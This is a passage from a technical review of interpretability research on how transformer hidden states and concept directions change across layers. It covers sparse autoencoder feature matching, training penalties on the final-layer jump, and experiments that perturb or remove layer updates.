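*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared each concept's direction at the start and end of its zones, using the last token of each sentence. It covered 17 concepts in 29 models, or 493 concept-model pairs, with about 250 pairs of sentences per concept. The average cosine between the start and end directions was 0.285, or a turn of about 73°, and 15.4% of the concept-model pairs had a cosine below 0.1. The largest turn at any single layer was typically about 52°.

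Too few sentences could make a direction look unstable, so Henry split the sentences in half and estimated each direction twice. At the layer with the best separation, the cosine between the two estimates (the split-half cosine) averaged 0.970 in seven models. The check doesn't cover the start of a zone, where the estimate is probably noisier, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the result. If the true direction didn't change, the cosine between start and end would be roughly the square root of the product of the two layers' split-half cosines. A value of 0.285 would then require a split-half cosine below 0.1 at the start. Gemma 2 2B needs separate treatment because its split-half cosine was only 0.760 even at the best layer.

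The division into zones is a bigger problem. In 113 of the 493 pairs, one zone covered the whole network, so Henry was comparing the first layer with the last. Hidden states turn sharply at both ends of most models, and we would expect concept directions to turn with them. Wider zones also had lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53), so, as Henry acknowledges, the average partly reflects how the method divides the network. The figure of 0.285 therefore doesn't show that concept directions turn more than the rest of the hidden state.

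The ends of the zones don't seem to be special boundaries either. Excluding zones that end at the last layer, the average cosine between the direction at the end of a zone and the direction one layer later was 0.828, so the direction was still turning by about 34°. Henry found that removing directions from just after a zone reduced the final separation more than removing directions from its peak in 69% of the pairs. But compared with directions from other layers at similar depths, they did better in only 53%, which is no better than chance.

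### What a turn of 73° can mean

The model may have moved the concept to a new direction or built it up gradually. Or the method may have picked up different properties of the sentences at different depths. The cosine alone can't distinguish these explanations. Since each hidden state is the previous one plus an update,

$$m_\ell=m_{\ell-1}+\big(\bar u_\ell^{+}-\bar u_\ell^{-}\big),$$

where $\bar u_\ell^{+}$ and $\bar u_\ell^{-}$ are the average updates of the two groups. The direction can therefore turn when a layer adds something different to each group, even if it leaves the old difference untouched. Suppose the groups differ by 1 along some direction at the start of a zone, and later layers add a difference of 3.4 at right angles to it. The cosine between start and end is then 0.28, close to Henry's average, although the original difference is as large as before. Relocation could produce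 the same cosine. If the difference changed from (1, 0) to (0.28, 0.96), the model would have moved most of the concept out of its original direction.

The sentences may differ in wording as well as meaning. In the earliest layers, the last token has received little information from the rest of the sentence, so a difference there may come mostly from the final words. In later layers, attention has brought in more of the context. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry found that zones peaking in the first two layers mostly belonged to concepts, such as credibility, with strong cues in individual words. Language models wrote all the sentence pairs, so the method could also pick up patterns in the models' phrasing. Henry describes a test with human-written sentences in a matched style but has not run it.

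One of his experiments suggests some continuity between the early and late directions. In three models, he removed a concept's directions at the ends of its earlier zones and measured the separation at the end of its deepest zone. The separation fell in 37 of 42 cases, by 15% to 40% on average depending on the model. That would be surprising if the early and late directions represented unrelated properties of the text. But the result fits both relocation and gradual construction. To tell them apart, researchers could apply the early direction to later hidden states. If it still separated the sentences equally well, the model would have kept the original direction and added to it.

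### A rotation that all concepts share

Oskin's *Off-Axis, On Purpose* also tests for relocation, by checking whether a rotation fitted to ordinary text predicts how concept directions move between layers. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models about the size of GPT-2 Small and analysed the five that trained successfully. For each pair of neighbouring layers, he used Procrustes alignment to fit a rotation to the hidden states of ordinary tokens. This rotation explained 93% of the variation in a set of concept directions at the next layer, compared with 76% if he assumed that they had not moved. The shared rotation therefore accounts for about 70% of the variation that the no-movement assumption leaves unexplained.

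The concept directions turned together by about 29° per layer. Nine such turns in unrelated directions would reduce the cosine with the starting direction to about 0.30, close to Henry's average. Much of the turning Henry measured could therefore be shared relocation, unrelated to how the model forms any particular concept. The comparison is rough because Henry studied other models, many of them deeper, and his zones vary in width.

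The shared rotation may not serve any purpose. Suppose we approximate a layer's update by a linear map, $u\approx Ah$. Any square matrix *A* is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part *K*, for which $K^{\top}=-K$. Because $h^{\top}Kh=0$ for every *h*, the antisymmetric part adds a vector at right angles to the current state, so a layer can use it to make a large orthogonal update that relocates content. By Oskin's measure, the antisymmetric part's share of *A* was 0.675 to 0.687, close to the 0.706 expected for a random matrix. Relative to the size of their updates, the layers therefore rotate the state about as much as random matrices would. The orientation also seems arbitrary. Concept directions in models trained from different random starting points were about 90° apart, even after Oskin aligned the models by their output directions.

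### Where the answer arrives

Oskin also asked whether the model reaches its answer by rotating concepts towards the output. He applied the logit lens to each update and measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final scores. Attention updates stayed between 75° and 96° throughout. MLP updates stayed near 85° through most of the network and fell to about 55° at the end. The final prediction became the logit lens's top choice and stayed there from layer 9.2 on average, though for 39% of tokens this happened only at the last layer.

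Over the last few layers, the best single rotation explained only 38% of the change, and the hidden state became 1.74 times as long. The last few MLPs contributed almost all of the answer's score. Oskin concludes that the model works with concepts in directions that have little effect on the final prediction, and then adds the answer near the end.

Oskin suggests that the concepts stay away from the output directions because attention averages over tokens. If the value vectors pointed towards output tokens, the averaging would mix one token's prediction with another's. He tested this by rotating the value vectors 10° towards the output directions. This raised the prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated value vector, with no mixing, the two rotations did about equal damage. This is good evidence that mixing works better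 away from the output directions, at least in these small models.

The evidence that the answer is new is less conclusive. A poor fit to a single rotation doesn't rule out reweighting and relocation, because a rotation would also be a poor fit to a linear map that strengthens some directions more than others. Salfati's linear map reproduced most of the last layer's update in Mistral 7B. The logit lens could also have missed the answer in earlier layers. An update at 85° to the final scores may still affect the unembedding matrix's output by raising the scores of tokens other than the ones the model finally predicts.

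If Oskin's account is right, the steady turn of token representations in the middle layers mostly moves existing information, while the change in the last few layers adds something the output uses.

### Matching features between layers

Difference of means finds only the concepts that researchers choose. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

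$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function σ, together with the training method, keeps most entries of *z* at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction, and the matching entry of *z* is the feature's strength. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so they have to work out which features correspond across layers. They can compare the features' directions or check whether the features are active on the same tokens.

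In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared the activity of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small over 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed on if its activity had a correlation of at least 0.95 with that of a feature in the next layer. Some features lasted, such as one for panic that persisted through the first six layers. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers.

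A threshold of 0.95 is strict. If a feature continues at the next layer but its strength gains some independent variation, the correlation drops below 0.95 once that variation reaches about 11% of the feature's original variance. Many of the "new" features may therefore be old ones whose strength changed on some tokens, which is reweighting. Others seem to combine earlier features. A layer-2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer-1 features were too, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. The Estonia feature could come from a computation that requires both inputs, or it could be a narrower version of what the earlier features already represented.

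Balcells and colleagues also checked whether features that disappeared were still present in the part of the next hidden state that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They found no evidence of this. But they looked along each feature's old direction, so they could have missed a feature that the layer had moved to a different direction.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, traced features in Gemma 2 2B to the parts of the layer that might have produced them. For each feature in the hidden state after a layer, they found the most similar direction in the state before the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. They interpret the similarities as follows:

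| Similar direction in the previous state | Similar direction in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Carried over |
| Yes | Yes | Carried over and processed by the layer |
| No | Yes | Newly created |
| No | No | Unexplained |

On text, they checked which of these matches were active on the same token as the feature. In the first six layers, many features had no active match or matched only the previous state. Features that matched only the MLP output became more common around layer 18 of 26 and then declined, while features carried over from the previous state became more common. Laptev and colleagues infer that fewer new features form in the late layers. They also removed matched features to see whether the later feature switched off. Removing the most similar match worked better than removing one chosen at random from the five most similar, so the matches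 reflect some causal links.

The two studies seem to disagree about the late layers, where one found more turnover in GPT-2 Small and the other found fewer new features in Gemma 2 2B. But they used different definitions of a new feature as well as different models. If a feature keeps its direction but becomes active in fewer contexts, Balcells and colleagues would probably count it as new, while Laptev and colleagues could count it as carried over.

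### How separate dictionaries create new features

The main weakness of matching separate dictionaries is that a feature can look new just because the next autoencoder divides the same content differently. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) illustrates this with a toy example in which every input is either a cat or a dog, and both are pets. Given the same inputs, a dictionary with one feature learns a blend that is active on both animals, a dictionary with two has no feature that is active on both, and a dictionary with three has a separate "pet" feature that is active on both. Autoencoders for neighbouring layers often have the same number of features, but if they divided the content in these different ways, "pet" would seem to disappear and return.

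*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) reports that matching all features between layers becomes harder when more than 100 are active at once on average. Even features with closely matching directions may do different things. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) studies autoencoders trained on the vision model DINOv2 from different random starting points. It tests separately whether features have similar directions and whether they have similar effects on the output. The share of matched features that passed the output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. If the same holds in language models, matches may be less reliable in earlier layers.

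Comparing directions can also miss real connections. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) looked for cases in which a feature in the hidden state and a feature in the MLP's update jointly predict a feature at the next layer. The researchers then removed the update feature to see whether the later one changed. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, they found 38,125 strong effects. In 88.0% of these, the later feature had a cosine below 0.7 with both features that predicted it. In a preliminary test on Gemma 3 4B, limited to the 30,000 most promising combinations, the share was 53.6%. A method using a cosine threshold of 0.7 would have missed these connections and might have labelled the later features unexplained.

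### One dictionary for every layer

A shared dictionary avoids the matching problem. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder on the hidden states from all layers, treating each state as a separate example, so the same dictionary entry can be active at any layer. They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream carries content forward.

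Over 10 million tokens, a typical feature was active at many layers, but for a single token it was usually active at only one or a few, and these differed between tokens. In the models compared, the variance across layers of a feature's activity for one token was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. For example, if a feature's activity over all tokens is spread evenly across 24 layers and that ratio is 5%, its activity for one token has a standard deviation of about 1.5 layers.

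This pattern doesn't fit simple reweighting, in which the same features would continue with new strengths. A rotation shared by all tokens can't fully explain it either, because it would move a given feature out of its dictionary entry at the same layer each time. The timing seems to depend on the token, so averaging over tokens could hide abrupt changes in features, just as it can hide abrupt turns. But the autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each state, 32 in the main experiments, so a feature whose strength hasn't changed can drop off the list when others become stronger.

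Shared dictionaries can also make different features look the same. The risk is greatest with a crosscoder, which *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes as reconstructing several sources from one set of feature strengths, with a separate direction for each feature in each source. That study uses the parallel streams of a modified transformer as its sources. If the sources are layers, the reconstruction is

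$$\hat h_\ell=W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)}z+b^{(\ell)},$$

with the same *z* at every layer. A crosscoder can therefore follow a feature that changes direction. But suppose that in the training text, "France" in the early layers nearly always leads to "Paris" in the late layers. One entry could then represent both, with a "France" direction early and a "Paris" direction late, and the computation that produced "Paris" would look like relocation. Lawson and colleagues tried a similar design and abandoned it, partly because it can't show how a feature's activity changes across layers for a single token.

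### Whether new features cluster at jumps

None of these studies compares the layers where features appear with the layers where hidden states turn most sharply, so none tests the prediction directly. One indirect comparison comes from GPT-2 Small, where Pandey and colleagues found the largest turns in the first quarter of the layers, while Balcells and colleagues found the most turnover of features in later layers. This is weak evidence against a simple link between large turns and new features, because both measurements have problems.

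The results for Gemma 2 2B fit the prediction better. MLP-created features became more common near layer 18, close to where Lys and colleagues found the shift from the current token to the next one, although that shift has no exact location. Lawson and colleagues found that in larger models, hidden states at neighbouring layers are more similar and features are active at more layers. This suggests that features last for more layers when hidden states change direction less, but the study compared different models, not layers within one model.

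Researchers could test this directly by counting the features that become active in each token at each layer and checking whether the count rises when the token's hidden state turns sharply. They would also need a baseline for features that only look new. To get one, they could train two autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and count the features that don't match. Because both autoencoders are trained on the same layer, these mismatches can't come from new computation. If the number of new features exceeded this baseline mainly at jumps, and later layers also used those features, the case for new computation would be much stronger.

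## What happens when a layer's change is altered or suppressed

If a jump is an essential step in a model's computation, a model trained to avoid it should make worse predictions. Shibata and colleagues ran this test on the large change in direction that token representations undergo at the last layer of many language models. Other researchers altered hidden states or removed parts of updates in trained models, and their results show that an effect on the output is hard to trace back to one layer.

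### The jump at the last layer

The jump rate adds up every rise in displacement from a chosen layer ℓ to the last layer *L*:

$$\zeta_\ell=100\sum_{k=\ell}^{L}\max(0,\ \Psi_k-\Psi_{k-1}),$$

where $\Psi_k$ is the displacement at layer *k*. If the sum starts at the last layer, it has only one term. For example, if the second-to-last layer turns the state by 26° (a displacement of 0.05) and the last layer turns it by 60° (0.25), then $\zeta_L$ is 20.

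Shibata and colleagues measured eight open models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 100 text samples. In seven of them, $\zeta_L$ was between 4.6 and 22.2. In the eighth it was 0.48, but it rose to 12.7 when the sum started one layer earlier. This fits Gemma-7B, where the jump comes at the second-to-last layer. The exact values need checking, because one model's rate falls from 13.6 to 12.7 as the sum includes more layers, which is impossible under the formula.

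The jump grows during training. In Pythia 1B, $\zeta_L$ rose from 1.03 a fifth of the way through training to 11.2 at the end, and in Pythia 12B it rose from 1.10 to 10.0. Two OLMo models started higher and ended at similar values. The jump depends on more than the amount of training text. Of two 170-million-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens, the one given 20,000 weight updates had a jump rate of 1.93, and the one given 200,000 updates on smaller batches had a jump rate of 7.24.

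### Training a model without the jump

To suppress the jump, Shibata and colleagues added a penalty on displacement to the usual prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}w_\ell\Psi_\ell,\qquad w_\ell=\frac{e^{\alpha\ell}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha k}}.$$

The main experiments use a λ of 1. The value of α determines which layers the penalty affects most. If α is 0, all layers have equal weight. If α is 1, the last layer has about 63% of the weight and the one before it 23%. The penalty is spread across layers because penalizing only the last layer moved the jump to the second-to-last layer.

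They then trained Llama-style models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, with and without the penalty. The table shows the results for α = 1, with accuracy averaged over nine benchmarks.

| Model | Jump rate $\zeta_L$: standard / penalized | Average accuracy: standard / penalized |
|---|---|---|
| 170M, 12 layers | 7.24 / 0 | 47.5% / 48.5% |
| 1B, 16 layers | 5.42 / 0 | 55.8% / 56.2% |
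| 3.4B, 30 layers | 5.21 / 0 | 60.2% / 60.8% |

The paper's text gives 6.42 instead of 5.42 for the standard 1B model, but the penalty removed the jump whichever figure is correct. In the 3.4B model, the penalty reduced the average displacement at the last layer from the equivalent of a 32° turn to 5°, and each of the last three layers turned the state by less than 10°. Because of the final normalization, the last layer can affect the prediction only by turning the state. The penalized model's last layer turned it very little, yet the model did at least as well as the standard one.

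The evidence that suppressing the jump improves a model is weaker. When the researchers repeated the 170M experiment with ten random seeds, the average gain was 0.41 points, less than half the gain in the table. The standard model scored higher with three of the seeds. More than half of the average gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which the standard model's score varied by ten points between seeds. With a second training dataset, the penalized model scored higher with all five seeds, by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

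After instruction tuning, the penalized 3.4B model also scored higher on three tests in which GPT-4 judged its answers, averaging 4.67 against 4.28. The difference held over five seeds, but these varied only the instruction tuning, so they don't show how much the result would vary between pretraining runs. The experiments are good evidence that models of this size don't need the jump, but only modest evidence that it harms them.

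### Extra work or a change of form

Shibata and colleagues think the last layer jumps to make up for middle layers that do too little. If so, suppressing the jump should make the middle layers do more. In the penalized 3.4B model, most middle layers turned the state further than in the standard model, but only slightly. Layer 14, for example, turned it about 23°, compared with about 22° in the standard model. In the 170M model, only four of the twelve layers turned the state further.

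A more direct reason for doubt is that a penalty with equal weight on every layer reduced the turn at all twelve layers of the 170M model, yet average accuracy was 48.3%, compared with 47.5% for the standard model. Larger turns in the middle layers can't explain that gain. It may be due to chance, since the standard model's accuracy ranged from 47.3% to 48.5% over the ten seeds.

Alternatively, the last layer may mainly convert the state into the form that the unembedding matrix uses. Salfati's linear map, which reproduced most of the last layer's update in Mistral 7B, supports this explanation. If this explanation is correct, a model trained without the jump must bring its states into output form earlier. Shibata and colleagues found evidence of this when they used hidden states from intermediate layers to predict the next token. The penalized models had a lower prediction loss at every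 intermediate layer. This follows almost directly from the penalty near the end of the network, where a state that hardly turns afterwards already gives nearly the final scores, but less directly in the middle layers.

LayerSkip, one of the eight open models, seems to count against the conversion explanation. It is a version of Llama trained for early exit, so it can stop at an intermediate layer and predict from there, but it still has a jump at the last layer. If every layer uses the same output matrix, the intermediate states should already be close to output form, leaving little to convert. However, the paper describes LayerSkip in one place as using the original output matrix at every layer and in another as having additional classifiers. With separate classifiers, each layer could keep its own form, and the jump would be less surprising.

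Conversion still seems the better explanation, because it accounts for the earlier readability and doesn't depend on the middle layers turning the state further. Fitting linear maps to the last layers of the standard and penalized models would help settle this. If the jump is mostly conversion, a linear map should reproduce most of the standard model's last update, and a probe should find the same content before and after that update.

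### Training with only orthogonal updates

Oh and colleagues restricted updates differently. They trained image classifiers from scratch in which each module adds to the state only the component of its output that is orthogonal to the state, and compared them with standard versions. The table shows some of the results. The ViT models are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as tokens.

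| Model and dataset | Standard accuracy | Orthogonal updates only |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1k | 71.09% | 75.45% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 68.25% | 75.07% |
| ResNetV2-101, TinyImageNet | 63.77% | 65.78% |
| ResNetV2-50, CIFAR-100 | 77.90% | 77.43% |

The gains were large for ViT-B, but small or absent for most of the ResNets. The rule is meant to make modules contribute new directions, but it doesn't prevent reweighting. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 4, 0), where the first two directions stand for "asks for a capital" and "France", the update (5.33, −4, 0) is orthogonal to it and produces (8.33, 0, 0). This erases "France" and adds no new direction. After normalization, the result is the same as if the layer had subtracted (0, 4, 0). In general, an orthogonal update can turn the state in any direction by any angle less than 90°, so the rule restricts changes to the state's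 length more than changes to its content.

Controlling the length of the states may explain some of the gain. In a smaller vision transformer, their length typically grew and then shrank during training with standard updates, but levelled off with orthogonal ones. The modules' outputs also came to point more in the direction of the current state, even though orthogonal updates discard that component.

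These results don't show what the updates in a trained language model do. The classifiers were trained under the rule from the start, so every module could adapt to it, and they classify images instead of predicting text. The experiment by He and colleagues is more relevant because it rescaled the parallel part of the MLP outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model that had already learned to use both parts.

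### Disturbances that later layers undo

Later layers can hide the effect of altering a trained model. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested this in ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda first removed the part of each hidden state that lay along the unembedding vector of the token the model was about to predict, then found the few directions along which the remainders varied most across prompts. There were about four such directions for short questions.

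Guda then rotated the part of the state in these high-variance directions once, by about 102° on average, about an eighth of the way through the model. By the second-to-last layer, that part was within 2° of its normal direction in the seven dense models, in which every token passes through the whole of each MLP. It was still off by 1.8° to 4.7° in the other three, which are mixture-of-experts models and send each token through only some of their MLPs. On more varied prompts, one of these three was still off by about 30°.

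Guda describes the recovery as repair by later layers, but some of it may be dilution. If the high-variance part grows 50-fold by the end of the model and the disturbance stays the same size, a turn of 102° shrinks to less than 2° without any layer correcting it. Such growth is possible, since Hollowell found that whole hidden states in Gemma 2 27B became about 46 times as long. To tell repair from dilution, researchers would need to check whether the disturbance itself gets smaller.

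Because the models recovered from single rotations, Guda also rotated the high-variance directions at every step while the model generated text. This time the rotation came about 70% of the way through the model, and the prompts were openings of stories. The first generated token differed from the unaltered model's in 64% of cases, compared with 28% when Guda rotated the directions with the next-highest variance. Rotating the high-variance directions often changed the kind of response as well as its content, for example from a story to advice about writing.

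A disturbance can affect the output without persisting across generated tokens, since the rotation often changed the first token before it could repeat over later ones. Depth is a more likely reason that token changed so often, because a rotation at 70% of the model's depth leaves fewer layers to repair or dilute it. The two experiments also used different prompts and rotated different numbers of directions. To isolate the effect of persistence, researchers would have to compare single and repeated rotations at the same layer.

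The size of the disturbance matters too. As a control, Guda rotated twelve random directions, and on average the output first differed only around token 23. The high-variance set also had twelve directions, but the random ones probably held much less of the state, so rotating them would have changed the state less. The control's late change is therefore weak evidence that the high-variance directions have a special function.

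Another of Guda's experiments compared changing the direction of the rest of the state, which includes nearly all of its dimensions, with changing its length. Scrambling the direction while preserving the length changed the next-token probabilities about 60 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as halving the length. Some of this difference is expected from the architecture, because halving nearly the whole state is close to a purely parallel change, which normalization removes from the next sublayer's input. The scrambling also moves the state almost three times as far, so the two disturbances are not equally large.

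Repair by later layers makes it hard to interpret any experiment that removes one layer. Suppose layer 20 raises the score for "Paris" by 6 points. If researchers delete it, later layers add 5 points more than they normally would, so the score falls by only 1. Layer 20 then looks unimportant, although it supplied most of the answer in the ordinary run. Patrawala and colleagues found a similar partial restoration when they removed one layer's update. Deleting a layer can also give later layers unfamiliar inputs, which can make the deleted layer look more important than it is.

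This affects the layer skipping in Llama 3.1 70B, the layer deletions and swaps in smaller models, and the replacement of layers with token-by-token maps. A large effect shows that the rest of the model depends on the layer's usual output, while a small effect shows only that the model can do without it. To measure a layer's direct contribution, researchers can remove its update and hold all later updates at their original values. Comparing the result with that of an ordinary deletion shows how much the later layers compensate for the damage or make it worse.

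### Results that need several layers

A result can also depend on several layers at once. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate the part of an update that appears only when a chosen group of layers acts together. If $u_j(h)$ is the update that layer *j* makes when it receives the state *h*, the joint part for layer *i* followed by layer *j* is

$$J_{ij}(h)=u_j\big(h+u_i(h)\big)-u_j(h).$$

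The joint part of two layers' effect is the difference between what the later layer adds with the earlier one in place and what it adds without it. Suppose the state for "is" starts as (3, 0, 0), which represents only "asks for a capital". Layer 19 adds "France", (0, 4, 0), and layer 20 adds "Paris", (0, 0, 2), but only if both "asks for a capital" and "France" are present. Without layer 19, layer 20 adds nothing, so the joint part is (0, 0, 2), and producing the answer takes both layers.

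For a larger group *T*, Kim and Lim run every subset *S* of its layers in the original order, skipping the others. If $F^S(h)$ is the resulting state, the joint part is

$$J_T(h)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}F^S(h),$$

where |*S*| is the number of layers in *S*. The alternating signs cancel everything that a smaller group can explain. With three layers, for instance, the formula starts with the result of all three, subtracts the results of the three pairs, adds back those of the single layers and subtracts the original state.

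Kim and Lim applied this to groups of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models and divided the length of the joint part by the length of the last layer's update. This ratio rose during pretraining in all seven models and for every group size. In Pythia-1.4B, it went from 0.35 to 0.58 for pairs, from 0.14 to 0.52 for groups of three, and from 0.02 to 1.23 for groups of six. It started to rise clearly only after about 2 billion tokens of training. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce joint effects as large as those in the trained models.

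The value can exceed 1, so it is not a share of the update. For six layers, the joint part is a signed sum of 32 versions of the last layer's update, 31 of them from runs that skip layers. If the 32 versions were unrelated and equally long, their sum would be almost six times as long as one of them. Part of the increase for large groups may therefore come from trained layers responding erratically to unusual inputs.

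A joint part also doesn't have to contain anything new. If layer 20 only removes the "France" component that layer 19 added, the joint part is (0, −4, 0). The corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found also develop during training, so they may account for some of the growth.

To test whether the joint parts matter, Kim and Lim subtracted them from the hidden state after the last layer of the group and, as a control, subtracted a random vector of the same length instead. Subtracting the joint part did more damage than subtracting the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809, while the random vector doubled it. The damage was much smaller in Amber-7B, where perplexity rose to at most 2.7 times its original value.

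Later layers clearly depend on these joint parts, but Lee and Heimersheim's results suggest that random vectors are a lenient control. The damage in Pythia-6.9B also varies greatly with group size. It is about 7-fold for pairs, 809-fold for groups of three and 63-fold for groups of four. A few unusual tokens or layers might cause much of the damage. For instance, removing a joint part could prevent a massive activation that later attention heads rely on.

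Layers tended to interact more strongly where the representation changed more. In all seven models, pairs of layers with a lower CKA tended to have a larger joint part, with rank correlations from −0.19 to −0.66. This link isn't reliable enough for choosing which layers to remove. In Amber-7B, removing the neighbouring pair ranked safest by CKA raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the pair ranked riskiest raised it only to 26.9.

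If a result depends on several layers, the largest change in a token representation's direction may come at the layer that writes the result, at a layer that prepared for it, or at neither. A search for one layer where the computation begins could therefore fail even though the model computes something new.

### Information that is readable before it is used

The definition of new computation also requires that later layers or the output use the result, which can happen long after a probe first detects it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) examines this delay for information about how expert a model's conversation partner is. Llama-3.3-70B played both speakers in 28 dialogues about planning a research project. Each speaker was a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor, and was instructed not to state their background, so the model had to infer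 its partner's expertise from how the partner wrote.

The researchers trained probes on the hidden state just before the model began its next turn, checking every fourth layer. The probes identified the partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy (chance was 25%). By layer 40, accuracy was close to chance. The probes could still identify the speaker's own role, which the prompt described, at every layer checked.

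They then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise, such as a student in one and a professor in the other. At a chosen layer, they added the difference between the two hidden states to the state in one dialogue, then ran the remaining layers. They measured the effect with a probe on the last layer. An effect of 0 meant the edit changed nothing, and 1 meant the probe's output matched the other dialogue. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 on.

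Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model represents its partner's expertise early but doesn't act on it until around the middle of the network. There is another explanation, similar to the one for Haim and McNamee's edits of the last token. Adding the difference between two states turns one into the other, so the edit replaces everything in that state, not just the partner's expertise. After an edit at layer 8, attention can still bring in information from the original conversation and overwrite the change, but by layer 40 most of that information has already arrived. The shift may therefore mark when this token has finished gathering context, rather than when the model starts to use its estimate of expertise.

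The effect on the model's behaviour is also less clear than the title suggests. The main measure is a probe on the last layer, even though probes for partner expertise were close to chance from layer 40 onwards. Edits at later layers changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, but the KL divergence was only around 10<sup>−8</sup>. Both can be true if the model was almost certain of its next token and the edit mainly reordered very unlikely alternatives, in which case the edit hardly affected what the model would write. A stronger test would change only the direction for expertise, at every token that carries it, and measure whether the model's replies become simpler or more technical.
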